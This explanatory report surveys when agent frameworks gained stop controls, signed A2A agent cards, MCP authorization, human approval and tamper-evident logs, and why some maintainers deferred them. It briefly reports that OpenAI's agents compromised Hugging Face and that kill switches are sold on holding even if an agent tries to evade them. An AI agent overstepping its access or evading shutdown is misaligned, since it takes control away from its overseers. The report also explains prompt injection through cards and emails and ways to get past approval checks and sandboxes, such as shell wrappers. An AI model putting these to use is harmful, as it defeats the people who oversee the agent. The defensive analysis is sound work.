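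By default, Eino cancels only the main agent. Developers must add an option to extend cancellation to sub-agents that the main agent uses as tools, and CloudWeGo advises, "When in doubt, don't add it." That may prevent accidental loss of work, but it is poor advice for an emergency. Eino's separate function for stopping a continuously running agent service does reach sub-agents, in both its immediate and graceful modes, so developers who test one function could easily make the wrong assumption about the other.

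Other projects make different compromises. AgentScope's *interrupt agent* says that an agent can be interrupted at any stage of a model or tool call, and that the conversation can then resume from a consistent state. Agno's *Cancel Team Run* warns that cancellation may not be immediate. In March 2026, developers of the coding agent OpenHands were reviewing *Add documentation for conversation.interrupt() feature*, which explains that the existing pause function waits for the current model call to finish, while a newer one cancels the call at once.

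The developers did not necessarily build cancellation first. AutoGen's cancellation token came with its redesign, and Eino's cancel function first appeared in a test release of version 0.9.

### One run or the whole fleet

It would make sense for a framework to offer a way to cancel one run before it offers a way to halt every agent. Cancelling a run requires a connection to one piece of work, usually in the same program, while halting every agent requires a list of all the runs, a way to reach each machine, and a rule about who may give the order. Even cancelling one run becomes harder when several servers share the work. Another Go framework, maintained by trpc-group, has a separate setting for when the cancel request may reach a different server from the one running the agent. The servers must then share a store of session data so that the request can reach the right one.

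But the available dates don't establish that order. AutoGen's token, Eino's cancel function and the drain control in LangChain's *RunControl* each act on one run, but LangChain's platform had a broader control before LangGraph 1.2. In *How to propagate cancellation across multi-level LangGraph agents*, sudokpr asked how to stop agents that ran as separate services. The reply included a command to cancel every running job in all conversations. It was posted no later than 28 March 2026, about a month before the test version of the drain control. SynthOrg's first shutdown procedure also applied to every agent in the process.

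Who operates the servers may explain the availability of stop controls better than time does. A library can stop the run it started, but it normally has no record of runs started by other copies. A hosting platform already keeps a list of runs, so adding a command to cancel them all takes less work, though the command can only stop agents the platform hosts.

### Kill switches as separate products

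Some companies now sell control across many agents as a separate product, partly for commercial reasons. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, offers Agent Kill Switch as part of Agent Fabric, its product for managing agents. An operator can use the switch to stop a single request, a session, one agent or everything belonging to a customer account. It blocks the agent's access to models and neighbouring agents, and keeps a tamper-evident record of who ordered the stop. A "Restore" command reverses the stop.

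AutoGen, Eino and ADK's TypeScript version can all cancel a single run, so MuleSoft understates what frameworks offer when it claims that on most platforms the only option is to shut down the whole runtime, including the healthy agents. The claim is more reasonable for a company whose agents use several frameworks, because AutoGen's cancellation token can't stop an Eino agent. MuleSoft also says that Restore returns an agent to its exact earlier state without manual data repair, but restoring the agent can't undo an email it sent or a payment it made before the stop. An agent that reached a model without going through MuleSoft's gateway would presumably escape the block.

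Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (September 2026) treats such products as part of a wider effort to control advanced AI. It quotes MuleSoft's claim that the kill order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but gives no test results for the product. It also reports that OpenAI was working towards "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" after its agents compromised the AI platform Hugging Face. In the procedure Axios describes, an AI monitor alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. At the rate in the SynthOrg example, 50 agents could make 9,000 calls in that time. An automatic stop would avoid the wait but interrupt harmless work whenever the monitor raised a false alarm.

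Limited means of intervention are also a problem in finished products. The AI Agent Index (2025), a survey of 30 agents, found that browser agents work with high autonomy and allow only limited intervention during a task.

### When the user can end the process

A developer who runs one agent in a terminal can press Ctrl+C or, if that fails, have the operating system kill the process. Neither method depends on the agent's reasoning, so the developer can stop the agent even if the framework has no stop function. A project meant only for this use hasn't deferred a safety control by leaving this job to the operating system. The main exception is work running outside the process, such as a background program the agent started or a job on another server, which these methods may not stop.

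Ending the process on a shared server stops everyone's agents, so it is a poor substitute for cancelling one run. The CrewAI user who restarted a Docker instance could stop the agents, but lacked the more precise control they asked for. The Enterprise customer with the hung crew had no way to stop it, because CrewAI operated the service. Kasal's missing stop button can count as a deferral even though an administrator could shut down the server, because the requested feature would stop one job and leave the rest running.

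## Identity and signing between agents

An operator can stop an agent on their own servers, but not one that another company runs. The operator's main decision about an outside agent is whether to send it any work, which depends on knowing whose agent it is. Suppose the bookkeeper's firm uses a tax company to file its sales tax returns, and the two companies' agents communicate through A2A.

When the firm's agent sends in the month's figures, the tax company's server has to establish who is asking (authentication) and decide what that customer may do (authorization). For example, a customer may file its own returns but not read anyone else's. Delegation means giving some of your authority to someone who acts for you. The bookkeeper delegates to the firm's agent, and the tax company's agent may delegate again by asking a third agent to look up a tax rate. Ideally, each agent in the chain gets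 only the authority it needs.

A signer has a secret private key and a matching public key that anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature from the exact contents of a document, and others use the public key to check it. A valid signature shows that someone holding the private key signed the document and that its contents haven't changed since, but it doesn't show that the signer is honest or has permission to do anything.

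A signed agent card covers an agent's published description and a signed message covers one request or reply, so each protects against attacks that the other misses.

### Two attacks and two signatures

The tax company's card lists its agent's name, skills, required login method and the address where it receives tasks. The firm's agent finds this card in an online directory. An attacker breaks into the directory and replaces the card with a copy that changes only the address. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks calls this attack "shadowing".

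If the firm's agent doesn't check the card, it sends the figures to the attacker. TLS, the encryption behind secure web addresses, doesn't prevent this. It lets the agent check that it has reached the server at the given address, but the attacker can get a valid certificate for their own address. Signing the message wouldn't help either, because the message is genuine and only its destination is wrong. But if the tax company signed the original card and the firm's agent already has the company's public key, the agent can detect that the signature doesn't match the altered card and stop before sending anything.

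Now suppose the card is genuine, but the message passes through a gateway that decrypts traffic, inspects it and encrypts it again. An attacker who controls the gateway changes the sales figure from $48,200 to $4,820. The card's signature still matches because the card hasn't changed. TLS protects the message on its way to and from the gateway, but not inside it. If the firm's agent had signed the message, the tax company's server could detect that the contents no longer matched the signature and reject the return.

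| Attack | Card signature | Message signature | TLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A replaced card gives the attacker's address | Detects it | Misses it | Misses it |
| A gateway changes the figure in a message | Misses it | Detects it | Misses it |
| Someone between two servers changes the figure | Misses it | Detects it | Detects it |

Neither signature lets the receiver detect that someone has resent a genuine message, unless the signed part includes a unique number or timestamp that the receiver checks.

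An attacker can try to get around a card signature by deleting it. AG2's *Card Signing*, a page from another open-source agent framework, explains that the framework's verifier rejects unsigned cards for this reason. The attacker can also sign the altered card with their own key. An A2A signature may include the address of a list of public keys, and the attacker can replace it with the address of a list they control. The signature then matches, but it only shows that the same person controls the card and the list. To catch this, the firm's agent has to get the tax company's key, or the address of its key list, from somewhere other than the card.

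Even a genuine card may contain a prompt injection, since its descriptions and example prompts can be passed to the client's model. A valid signature would show whose key signed the text but would not show that the text is safe.

### When card signatures arrived

Sources differ on which version of A2A introduced signed cards. In August 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation listed them among the additions in version 1.0, released that March. The programme of the AGNTCon + MCPCon conference (2026) also lists them as new in version 1.0, in its description of a talk by two A2A maintainers. But Surapaneni and Stephens (2025), in *Announcing a complete developer toolkit for scaling A2A agents on Google Cloud*, announced on 31 July 2025 that version 0.3 brought "the ability to sign security cards", evidently meaning agent cards.

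Ghumare resolves the disagreement by explaining that version 0.3 added a signature field and version 1.0 set the rules for producing and checking signatures. A card format published by Google Cloud supports this account, because it has the older layout but already includes the field. Earlier, version 0.2 gave agents a more formal way to state their authentication requirements, according to SecurityBrief Asia.

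The rules matter because a signature depends on every character of the card, and two programs can write the same card differently. The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* sets out the procedure for version 1.0:

1. The signer removes any existing signatures from the card, along with most fields that only hold a default value, such as an empty list of extensions.
2. It writes what remains in a standard form, with the fields in alphabetical order and no unnecessary spaces.
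3. It writes a short header that names the signing algorithm and the key.
4. It encodes the header and the card as plain text, joins them with a full stop and signs the result.

In symbols, the signature is

*s* = Sign(*k*, *E*(*h*) + "." + *E*(*c*))

where *k* is the private key, *h* is the header, *c* is the card in its standard form and *E* is the encoding. The client prepares the card in the same way and checks *s* with the public key. If the signer drops an empty list and the client keeps it, a perfectly genuine card will fail.

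It became possible to attach a signature in July 2025, and stable rules that let unrelated programs check each other's cards followed in March 2026. Using only the later date would overstate the wait for signatures by more than seven months.

Signing remains optional in version 1.0 of the specification. Cards MAY be signed, and clients SHOULD verify at least one signature before trusting a card, but a client that never checks signatures can still conform. A client that does check a signature MUST follow the prescribed steps and MUST NOT use an expired or revoked key.

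### How the libraries gained verification

Few developers write this kind of check themselves, so verification depended on the A2A project's own programming libraries. For Python, sokoliva proposed the code on 5 December 2025, marked it for release 0.3.22, and merged it a week later, 134 days after Google announced version 0.3. *Implement Agent Card Signing and Verification per Spec* (sokoliva, 2025) describes one function for creating a signer and another for creating a verifier. The verifier is an optional argument when a program fetches a card, so a developer who leaves it out gets no check.

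An automated reviewer pointed out a weakness in the first draft. A card's header specifies the algorithm used to sign it, so an attacker can specify a different one and sometimes trick the client into accepting a forged card. The reviewer recommended giving the verifier a list of acceptable algorithms. AG2's instructions for the released function include such a list and warn developers never to widen it to accept whatever algorithm a card specifies.

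The JavaScript library took longer. In February 2026, *Implementation of AgentCardSignature feature*, by guglielmo-san, was still a draft. An automated reviewer had found what it called a critical bug in the verification code and a case where the server would skip signing. Ghumare's guide, based on material he read on 17 August, includes the finished verification function. JavaScript developers therefore waited between six and about twelve and a half months after version 0.3.

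The libraries also adopted version 1.0 of the protocol at different times. The Python library's 1.0.0 release came on 20 April 2026, according to the A2A Project's *Releases* (2026), and the JavaScript library's came on 22 July. A company whose agents use both languages has to plan around the later release.

### What A2A leaves to others

A2A has a standard signature for cards but none for messages. For messages, it relies on TLS and login credentials. Agents in production MUST use encrypted connections, and a server MUST authenticate each request according to its declared requirements. Whoever builds the server decides what an authenticated client may do. These protections would not detect the altered figure in the tax example, because the gateway is a legitimate end of each connection.

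Other projects supply the missing signature. Envoys offers an add-on that signs A2A requests so the receiver can verify the sender. Bernstein's *Signed A2A message receipts* describes a receipt that contains a hash of the message, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. Bernstein also checks incoming agents' cards against the operator's list of trusted issuers. These add-ons help only when both companies use compatible ones.

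Delegation is also partly outside the protocol. If the tax company's agent needs authorization, for example to access the firm's bank records, it can pause the task and ask the client for it. If the client is also an agent, it can pass the request to whoever it works for. The A2A Project recommends sending any credentials directly to the agent that asked, because every agent that relays a credential may be able to read it. Ghumare adds that the pause doesn't authorize anything, and that a credential issued for one request shouldn't be assumed to cover later ones.

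Issue 1672 in A2A's tracker is a proposal to add an optional identity verification field to the agent card, containing a certificate, its issuer and an address where others can check it. It also promotes a particular service as the issuer. According to the proposal, receiving agents have no standard cryptographic way to verify a card. That was out of date, because the signature field already existed when the issue was opened. GitHub numbers issues and code changes in one sequence, and the A2A Project's *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* lists changes with numbers below 1672 as part of version 1.0.

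The request still identifies a real gap, because a signature doesn't establish who owns the key. Writers on the Agentic AI Foundation's website disagree about this. The foundation describes signed cards as a means of "cryptographic identity verification", while Ghumare writes that signing protects a card's integrity but "does not fix identity". Ghumare's description is more accurate when a client takes the key from an address in the card, though the foundation's is reasonable if the client already knows the owner's key.

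Version 1.0 has no field like the one requested in issue 1672, though the request may have come too late for that version. The request alone isn't enough to count the missing field as a deferral.

### MCP and the absent user

MCP's first specification, from November 2024, had no authorization. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) explains that the protocol originally connected a single application to a server process on the same computer. The omission was fairly reasonable in that setting, because the user normally controlled both programs. It became a more serious gap as people began to run MCP servers as remote services.

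The Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers added authorization in 2025. It was a main subject of the 18 June revision, according to the project's *Update on the Next MCP Protocol Release* (2025). The revision used OAuth, a standard way for a person to approve access in a browser. The client then receives a token, a string of characters that it attaches to later requests.

The July 2026 revision tightened the checks on which authorization server issued a response and tied a client's credentials to that server. It also recommends that clients identify themselves on each request, but a self-reported name doesn't authenticate the client.

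None of this works well when nobody is present to approve access. If the bookkeeper's agent checks the sales report at 2 a.m., no one is there to click "Allow". Developers often get around this by pasting in an access key or storing a long-lived token, and anyone who steals either can use it. Two proposals address different parts of this problem.

SEP-1932 would add Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) to MCP. DPoP ties a token to a private key held by the client. With each request, the client sends a short signed statement that includes the address it is contacting and the time. A thief who has the token but not the key can't produce this statement. However, standard DPoP doesn't sign the request body, so it wouldn't detect the altered sales figure.

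SEP-1933 proposes workload identity federation, which would let an agent prove its identity without a stored access key. A cloud platform already tracks which jobs it is running and can issue a short-lived signed statement about each one. An authorization server that trusts the platform checks the statement and gives the agent a token. A job that runs at 2 a.m. could then get access with its own identity.

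Both proposals were already in review on 9 March 2026, when Model Context Protocol (2026) published a roadmap that prioritized transport, communication between agents, governance and enterprise readiness. The roadmap listed "deeper security and authorization work" separately under "On the Horizon". The maintainers would support a volunteer working group and review proposals as time allowed, but would not start such work themselves in that cycle.

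The heading "enterprise readiness" makes security look more neglected than it was. It included logging in through a company's own account system, and most of the work delivered under it by July concerned authorization. The maintainers improved access for people and their applications but deferred the harder problem of an agent acting alone.

On 22 August, *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) replaced the March list and made agent identity and enterprise security one of five priorities. The new plans included finishing DPoP and defining a standard path for workload identity (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Both proposals therefore qualified for faster review.

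By 16 November, the official Model Context Protocol roadmap had moved the next specification release from December 2026 to 30 March 2027. Agent identity was still a priority, but DPoP wasn't final and the agent identity working group was still forming. Older proposals like these also needed sponsorship from a working group or the core maintainers before their next formal review. Even an accepted proposal must be final and merged by about 15 January, two and a half months before the release, to be included.

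SEP-1932 and SEP-1933 had therefore been in review for at least 252 days. Both controls count as deferred, because the maintainers had recognised the need for them but released a new specification in July without them. If the proposals go into the next release, they will arrive 386 days after the March roadmap. The later release date doesn't show that the identity work had slipped, since the whole release moved and the maintainers didn't promise either proposal for March in the roadmap.

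### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is an add-on that deployers can use to supply controls an agent framework lacks. In June 2026, its index of design records listed signed agent identity as accepted, meaning it was already implemented. The signatures use Ed25519, a common method with short keys. Under another accepted record, an agent that delegates work also passes on a "trust ceiling", so that the receiving agent can't gain more trust through the delegation.

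Liveness attestation, which is evidence that the agent behind a key is running at that moment, was still only proposed. A signature on a stored document can't provide this evidence. The proposal would add it to the handshake, the opening exchange in which two agents establish trust. An accepted record already requires one of the toolkit's handshakes to take less than 200 milliseconds, so there may be little time for extra checks.

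A way to recognise identities from other organisations, also only proposed, would let one organisation's agents use public keys that another publishes. A company can give each of its own agents a key and keep the list itself, but the bookkeeper's firm and the tax company have to agree on whose list to trust and what to do when someone steals a key. Signed identity is therefore easier to provide inside one company, although A2A's users often need it most between companies.

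These two proposals are records 5 and 7, and Microsoft had accepted 15 records with higher numbers. If the records are numbered in the order they were opened, the project worked on many other decisions while leaving these two under review. A proposed record is weaker evidence than a roadmap priority that the maintainers think a control is needed, because "proposed" only means that the decision is under review. The two controls count as deferrals if the maintainers agree that the toolkit should have them.

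### Does an optional signature count as deferred?

The A2A project recognised card signatures as relevant and added a place for them in July 2025, but it has not announced a plan to make them compulsory. Under the definition used here, whether to sign is the deployer's decision, and the lack of a requirement isn't a deferral.

Signature verification in the libraries, by contrast, was deferred, even though the maintainers never announced a delay. The same project publishes the specification and the libraries, but for months after version 0.3 its Python and JavaScript users had a signature field and no ready-made way to check it. The need was on record, since the JavaScript change that added verification also closed a separate request for it.

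There is a good argument against requiring every card to have a signature. If all of a company's agents run on one private network and get their cards from a known server, TLS already provides much of the protection, while signing would require the company to store its keys safely, replace them periodically and withdraw stolen ones. AG2 lets a server publish signatures from an old and a new key together so that keys can be replaced gradually, but someone still has to manage the process. A compulsory signature would also do little against an attacker with their own key unless clients knew which keys to trust.

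Card signatures are left to the deployer, but they are harder to adopt than a sandbox, which a deployer can set up without anyone else's cooperation. A signature works only if one organisation signs and another checks. A client that insists on signatures can't use any agent whose owner doesn't provide them, and the owner gains little from signing if most clients never check. Lumar's *A2A agent card*, which describes a commercial checking tool, treats a malformed signature as a fault but tells owners that "unsigned cards are fine". The specification does allow unsigned cards, but this advice gives owners little reason to start signing.

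The sample code in the A2A Project's summary of version 1.0 has a more avoidable problem. It verifies a card if the card has a signature and otherwise continues without checking, so an attacker can defeat the check by deleting the signature. AG2 also keeps signing optional, but it closes this gap by requiring a signed card from every agent reached through a configuration where the deployer has turned verification on. To do that, the deployer must first install an extra component, obtain a trusted key and configure the verifier.

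The bookkeeper's firm could reasonably do this for the tax company, because the two have a contract and someone can confirm the right key by phone. An agent that searches a public directory for the cheapest translator has no such relationship with the agents it finds, so its deployer would need a directory or certificate issuer to confirm their identities. A2A doesn't define a standard registry, and Ghumare notes that the deployer has to build or buy one.

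## Approval, permissions and audit logs

When the tax company receives a properly signed message, it can be confident that the sales figures came from the bookkeeper's firm, but it can't tell whether anyone there wanted the agent to send them. The firm has to control that itself by limiting what the agent can do, requiring a person's approval for some actions, and keeping a record of what it does.

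Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. If the email tool can send only to addresses inside the firm, an injected instruction to send the customer list to a stranger fails even if nobody is monitoring the agent. OpenAI's *docs*, a documentation update for the Agents SDK, describes a filter that hides some of an MCP server's tools from the agent. But an agent needs some access to be useful, and it can misuse any access it has.

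Approval covers actions that the agent can take but shouldn't always take. It prevents harm only if the person who sees the request notices the problem. A log helps investigators find the mistake only after the agent has acted. If the log is tamper-evident, they can also detect whether anyone has altered an entry.

### When approval reached three frameworks

LangGraph supported human approval within 31 days of its first listed release. LangChain's *langgraph 1.2.24* (2026) lists releases back to 8 January 2024, and *Introducing LangGraph*, a LangChain newsletter from the same month, already mentions agents that wait for human approval. On 8 February, LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop with OpenGPTs and LangGraph* (2024) announced two functions for OpenGPTs, an application built on LangGraph. "Authorize" pauses before every tool call, and "Interrupt" lets the user stop a run.

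LangGraph's users had to decide where to pause for approval and write that step themselves. LangChain later built a ready-made approval step for risky tool calls into LangChain 1.0. *LangChain and LangGraph Agent Frameworks Reach v1.0 Milestones* (Runkle, 2025) announced that version on 22 October 2025, more than 20 months after Authorize.

Google released version 0.1.0 of ADK for Python on 9 April 2025 (Google, 2026) and added tool confirmation in version 1.14.0 on 10 September, 154 days later (Google, 2025). In between, Google's *What's new with Agents* declared version 1.0.0 "production-ready", so ADK carried that label for 113 days without built-in confirmation. In March 2026, Google's *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools* still marked the feature as experimental.

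The OpenAI Agents SDK for Python took longest. OpenAI announced it on 11 March 2025 (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI Agents SDK*). On 28 March, jleva12 (2025), in *human-in-the-loop*, asked for a way to hold a tool call until a person accepted it. A maintainer suggested searching the closed issues, which implies that others had already asked. A bot marked the issue stale on 7 April and again on 5 May. Around the end of April, adhishthite, in *Human-In-The-Loop Architecture should be implemented on top priority!*, made a more detailed request.

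On 24 December, seratch (2025), a project member, submitted code to resolve adhishthite's request and assigned it to the 0.7.x milestone. The code missed that series and shipped in version 0.8.0, which OpenAI (2026) dates to 5 February 2026. In the release notes, OpenAI listed approval first among the key changes. By then, users had waited 331 days since the announcement and 314 since jleva12's request. The documented deferral is only 43 days if counted from the milestone assignment, but that is probably too short, because seratch modelled the design on OpenAI's TypeScript edition, which already had approval.

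Part of the difference between LangGraph and OpenAI's framework may come from their designs. LangChain's *Making it easier to build human-in-the-loop agents with interrupt* (2024) credits LangGraph's support for human-in-the-loop agents to the state it already saved at every step. In OpenAI's framework, seratch had to add a way to save and rebuild a half-finished run. An early tester found that one saved conversation had 22 entries instead of 20, and seratch reported a fix 16 days later. Such problems can explain some weeks of the delay, but not the eight months before December.

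| Framework | Stopping a run | Approval | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 8 February 2024, in OpenGPTs | 8 February 2024 at the latest | Not established |
| ADK for Python | Still an open request in April 2026 | 10 September 2025 | 10 September 2025, perhaps not the first |
| OpenAI Agents SDK for Python | 24 April 2025 | 5 February 2026 | 15 April 2026 |

Frameworks add approval at different points relative to other safety controls. OpenAI added approval to its SDK more than nine months after its release notes listed a way to cancel a streamed run, and about ten weeks before OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) introduced built-in sandboxes. Google added approval and a sandbox for its GKE cloud service in the same ADK release. A different ADK sandbox lost its experimental label in January 2026, according to Google (2026), while confirmation was still labeled experimental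 in March. SynthOrg planned to add approval last, four milestones after the sandbox and the shutdown procedure.

### OpenClaw's prompts

OpenClaw originally required approval for any command that wasn't on a list, but later weakened the default. In March 2026, OpenClaw's *exec-approvals.md* still listed denial as the default when the program couldn't display an approval request. By April, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* described a no-approval "YOLO" mode as "now the default host behavior", so commands run without a prompt unless owners tighten the settings.

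OpenClaw's maintainers say that approval prompts arrive faster than anyone can read them, and that after a few minutes users switch to YOLO mode so that work can continue. This prompt fatigue may help explain the new default, though the maintainers don't give it as the reason.

Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and one request is harmful. A user who properly reads one request in ten has a 10% chance of catching it. Now suppose a better policy requires approval for only 20 requests, and the user reads them all. If the policy has an 80% chance of including the harmful request, the user is eight times as likely to catch it, with a tenth of the prompts. These numbers are invented, but they show why fewer prompts can protect users better if the policy selects the right requests.

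An approval rule that checks only the outer command can miss a program nested inside it. For example, "rm" deletes files, but someone can wrap it inside "bash -c", which starts a second shell and passes it the deletion as text. The rule finds only "bash" and may let the command through. OpenClaw now checks the commands inside common wrappers and won't treat the whole command as safe if it contains a program that isn't allowed. The approval window also highlights the programs found inside the wrapper.

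PowerShell, the command language common on Windows, is harder to interpret. Wider support is on OpenClaw's roadmap, so it counts as deferred. OpenClaw currently blocks the forms it can't interpret, which means the delay mainly inconveniences PowerShell users.

A script can also change after approval but before it runs. OpenClaw tries to tie each approval to one particular file, which the maintainers call a "best-effort" measure. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the program blocks the run if it can't identify exactly one file.

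Knowing exactly what a command does isn't enough to tell whether the owner wants it run. Deleting last year's reports is right if the bookkeeper asked for a clean-up but wrong if the task was to fix one report, and a fixed list can't distinguish the two cases. OpenClaw's maintainers are experimenting with approval that depends on the task. For users of OpenAI's models, OpenClaw already offers Auto Review, in which a separate agent, instead of a person, reviews actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. The reviewer doesn't get tired, but it is also a model, and an attacker may be able to influence what it reads.

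Owners can also answer requests in Slack, Telegram or iMessage. In iMessage, a "Like" reaction allows a command once and a "Dislike" refuses it. OpenClaw accepts reactions only from listed approvers and ignores those from its own account, so the agent can't approve its own requests.

### How an approval feature can protect little

In both the OpenAI SDK and Google's ADK, developers turn approval on tool by tool. If the developer of a bookkeeping agent requires approval for the email tool but forgets the shell, the agent may be able to send the same email with a shell command. Giving the agent only the tools it needs (least privilege) would help, since an agent without a shell can't use one to bypass the check.

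Developers can also set approval conditions that are too narrow. One example in OpenAI's documentation requires approval for an email only if its subject line contains "refund". That may suit a support desk worried about refunds, but an injected instruction could make the agent email out the customer list under the subject "Hello" without triggering an approval request.

A reviewer can weaken the check as well. In OpenAI's framework, an approval normally covers one call, but the reviewer can choose "always approve", which lets later calls through automatically. A bookkeeper who chooses it after ten harmless emails won't be asked to review the eleventh. For shell commands, the developer can supply code that approves requests automatically, which is useful in tests but risky if left in the finished product.

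### When nobody answers

jleva12 also asked what should happen if a person doesn't respond promptly, and nobody in the thread answered that part. The framework can wait, deny the request or escalate it to someone else.

LangChain states that a LangGraph interrupt waits indefinitely. A paused run takes up only storage, and someone can resume it months later on another machine. Waiting is safe in that nothing happens without permission, but a request can be out of date by the time someone approves it. If the agent asks on Friday to pay an invoice and the bookkeeper pays it by hand over the weekend, approving the request on Monday pays it a second time. The software may also change while a request is pending, so OpenAI advises developers to save a version number with each one.

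SynthOrg's early specification included only "wait forever" in the first product and deferred the other timeout policies to milestone 5 or later. This was a sensible first choice because it needs no timer or list of backup reviewers, and it can't treat a reviewer's absence as approval. The design also reduced the main drawback, because a waiting agent would save the blocked task and start another. But a payment due at midnight would still be late if the reviewer hadn't responded by then, and the policy wouldn't alert a second person.

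Denial suits actions that are safe to skip. Temporal is a system that manages long-running jobs, and in its sample *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, an unanswered request times out after five minutes. An overnight task would then fail if nobody replied, although its owner could run it again. According to OpenClaw's June documentation, also titled *Exec approvals*, the default is to deny an action that needs a prompt when no approval screen is reachable. Owners can instead allow listed commands or choose a setting called "full". Allowing an action because nobody answered is the most dangerous policy, since an attacker only has to wait until nobody is there to respond.

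Escalation works better for urgent decisions, but it requires an up-to-date list of people with authority to decide. It also needs a rule for when none of them replies, so it only postpones the choice between waiting and denying the request.

adhishthite had asked OpenAI for timeouts and escalation along with approval. seratch's change closes that request, but neither its description nor the release notes mention either function. Developers can build a timeout around a saved run, but OpenAI left that part to them.

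### Debugging traces and audit records

A debugging trace records the steps of a run to help developers find out why it failed. It can be incomplete, because developers using the Agents SDK can turn tracing off or exclude sensitive data. An investigator needs a record that covers every relevant action, shows who requested and approved each one, and is still available when needed. The agent must also be unable to rewrite the record, which it might be able to do if the log is an ordinary file and the agent has a shell.

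A common way to make a log tamper-evident is to chain its entries with hashes:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the new entry, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash and *H* is the function that computes the fingerprint. If someone changes entry 40 in a log of 100, its hash no longer matches. They can recompute hashes 40 to 100 to hide the change, but the last hash will then differ from any copy the firm has stored elsewhere. Without an outside copy or a signature, the chain gives little protection against someone who controls the whole log. It also can't reveal an action the software never logged.

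All three frameworks added tracing first. LangChain's January 2024 newsletter advertised tracing through LangSmith, its separate developer platform. OpenLink Software's *April 2026 Release* lists tracing in the Agents SDK's March 2025 launch, and OpenAI was adding to its tracing documentation by the end of April 2025. Google also updated ADK's developer interface that April to show an agent's planned steps and actions, about five months before adding tool confirmation.

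Tamper-evident logs appear mainly in projects built around governance. By June 2026, Microsoft had accepted design records for a hash chain and an append-only audit store in its Agent Governance Toolkit, but the index of records doesn't show when either shipped. SynthOrg has a signed, chained log that is off by default. MCP's maintainers included audit trails in their March 2026 plans for enterprise users.

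One explanation for this order is that developers need traces themselves. They want to know why an agent called the wrong tool as soon as they start building it, long before an auditor may ask. The frameworks' own presentation of tracing supports this explanation. OpenAI describes it as a way to "view, debug and optimize" workflows, and Google put its trace display in the interface where developers test their agents.

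Traces may also have come first because they are easier to build, since recording a step doesn't require pausing the loop. That could explain why traces preceded approval, but it is a weaker explanation for why audit logs came later. Adding a hash to each entry takes little code once the entries exist, so if ease decided the order, tamper-evident logs should have followed soon after traces. But storing those logs securely for years is harder, and the dates alone aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

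Some users want audit records from the start. One, adhishthite, asked for each human intervention to appear in the run's history, especially for healthcare, law and finance. Agno's *How to add human-in-the-loop controls to AI agents* describes a setting that either blocks an action until an administrator approves it or logs the action for audit without preventing it.

OpenAI's approval function is closer to what a developer needs because it stores the decision so that the run can resume. But in the documentation's examples, the program passes only the pending call, the answer and whether to remember it. A developer who wants to know later who approved the call has to record the name separately.

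## The reasons maintainers give

OpenAI left approval timeouts to developers and did not explain why in the code change or the release notes. Other maintainers have given six basic arguments for leaving a control out or postponing it.

Three of these arguments come from comments that Shen and colleagues collected from developers who had acknowledged a reported flaw but not fixed it. Shen and colleagues do not date the comments, but GitHub numbers comments in posting order. Judging by those numbers, a MetaGPT developer wrote first, then one from LlamaIndex and then one from Langflow, probably all in 2024. The other three come from plans and announcements that maintainers published themselves.

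### No protection is complete

Langflow is a web application for building agents by connecting components on a screen. In version 1.0.12, one component let attackers run their own code on the server. *CVE-2024-42835* (2024), an entry in the OSV database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10. A Langflow developer said that no security update to the component was worth making. The developer added that even a sandbox wouldn't be enough, because "there are too many ways to escape it", and that administrators should simply not let clients execute code.

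The part about sandboxes makes this argument:

1. Attackers can escape any sandbox that Langflow might add.
2. A protection that attackers can escape isn't worth building.
3. So a sandbox isn't worth building.

The first premise is close to true, given enough skill and time. The second is wrong as a general rule, because a sandbox that stops most attacks prevents most of the losses. It can be defended on the grounds that a weak protection makes people careless. Suppose a protection stops a share *q* of attacks, but people who trust it expose their agents to *r* times as many. Successful attacks become rarer only if

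*r* × (1 − *q*) < 1

False confidence would have to increase users' exposure to attacks fivefold to cancel the benefit of a sandbox that stops 80% of them. For a filter that stops 20%, a 25% increase would be enough. The concern therefore justifies being wary of weak filters, but it is a poor reason to reject strong sandboxes.

A LangChain developer made a similar point about the filters for PALChain, the component that ran model-written Python, but drew a different conclusion. The developer called filters that ban dangerous code "impossible to guarantee" and so retitled a proposed filter to avoid claiming it fixed the problem. This kept the partial protection and reduced the risk of false confidence.

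Langflow's later history supports the worry about weak protections. Its Python Interpreter component let code import only approved modules, by default just one mathematics module. According to IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow OSS PythonREPLComponent via Builtins Injection*, the restriction left Python's built-in functions available, including the one that imports other modules. On 14 July 2026, IBM's *Python Interpreter Sandbox Bypass Leading to Sensitive Data Exposure* disclosed a way around the component's validator that could expose passwords and access keys. Both restrictions worked inside the server's process, so they were closer to filters than to sandboxes.

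Roughly two years after the developer's comment, Langflow had a real sandbox. *Sandbox backends*, part of the documentation for version 1.13, describes an option to run the Python Interpreter's code in a small virtual machine. If a deployer configures this option and the virtual machine isn't available, Langflow returns an error instead of running the code unprotected. Langflow still doesn't isolate the code by default. The sandbox also doesn't cover custom components, whose code runs in the server process before Langflow uses any sandbox, as *Block custom components* explains.

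The incompleteness argument also has some force against approval steps, because a tired reviewer will miss some harmful requests and may still make everyone feel safer. The argument hardly applies to a cancel function. Most runs that need cancelling are stuck or mistaken and don't involve an agent resisting cancellation, so a stop button that works nine times out of ten is much better than none.

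### The deployer is responsible

The LlamaIndex framework connects language models to data. One feature turns a question in ordinary English into a command in SQL, the language most databases use, and runs it. The bookkeeper could use it to ask which customers owe money. But OSV's *CVE-2024-23751* (22 January 2024) warns that someone could also type "Drop the Students table" and delete a year's student records.

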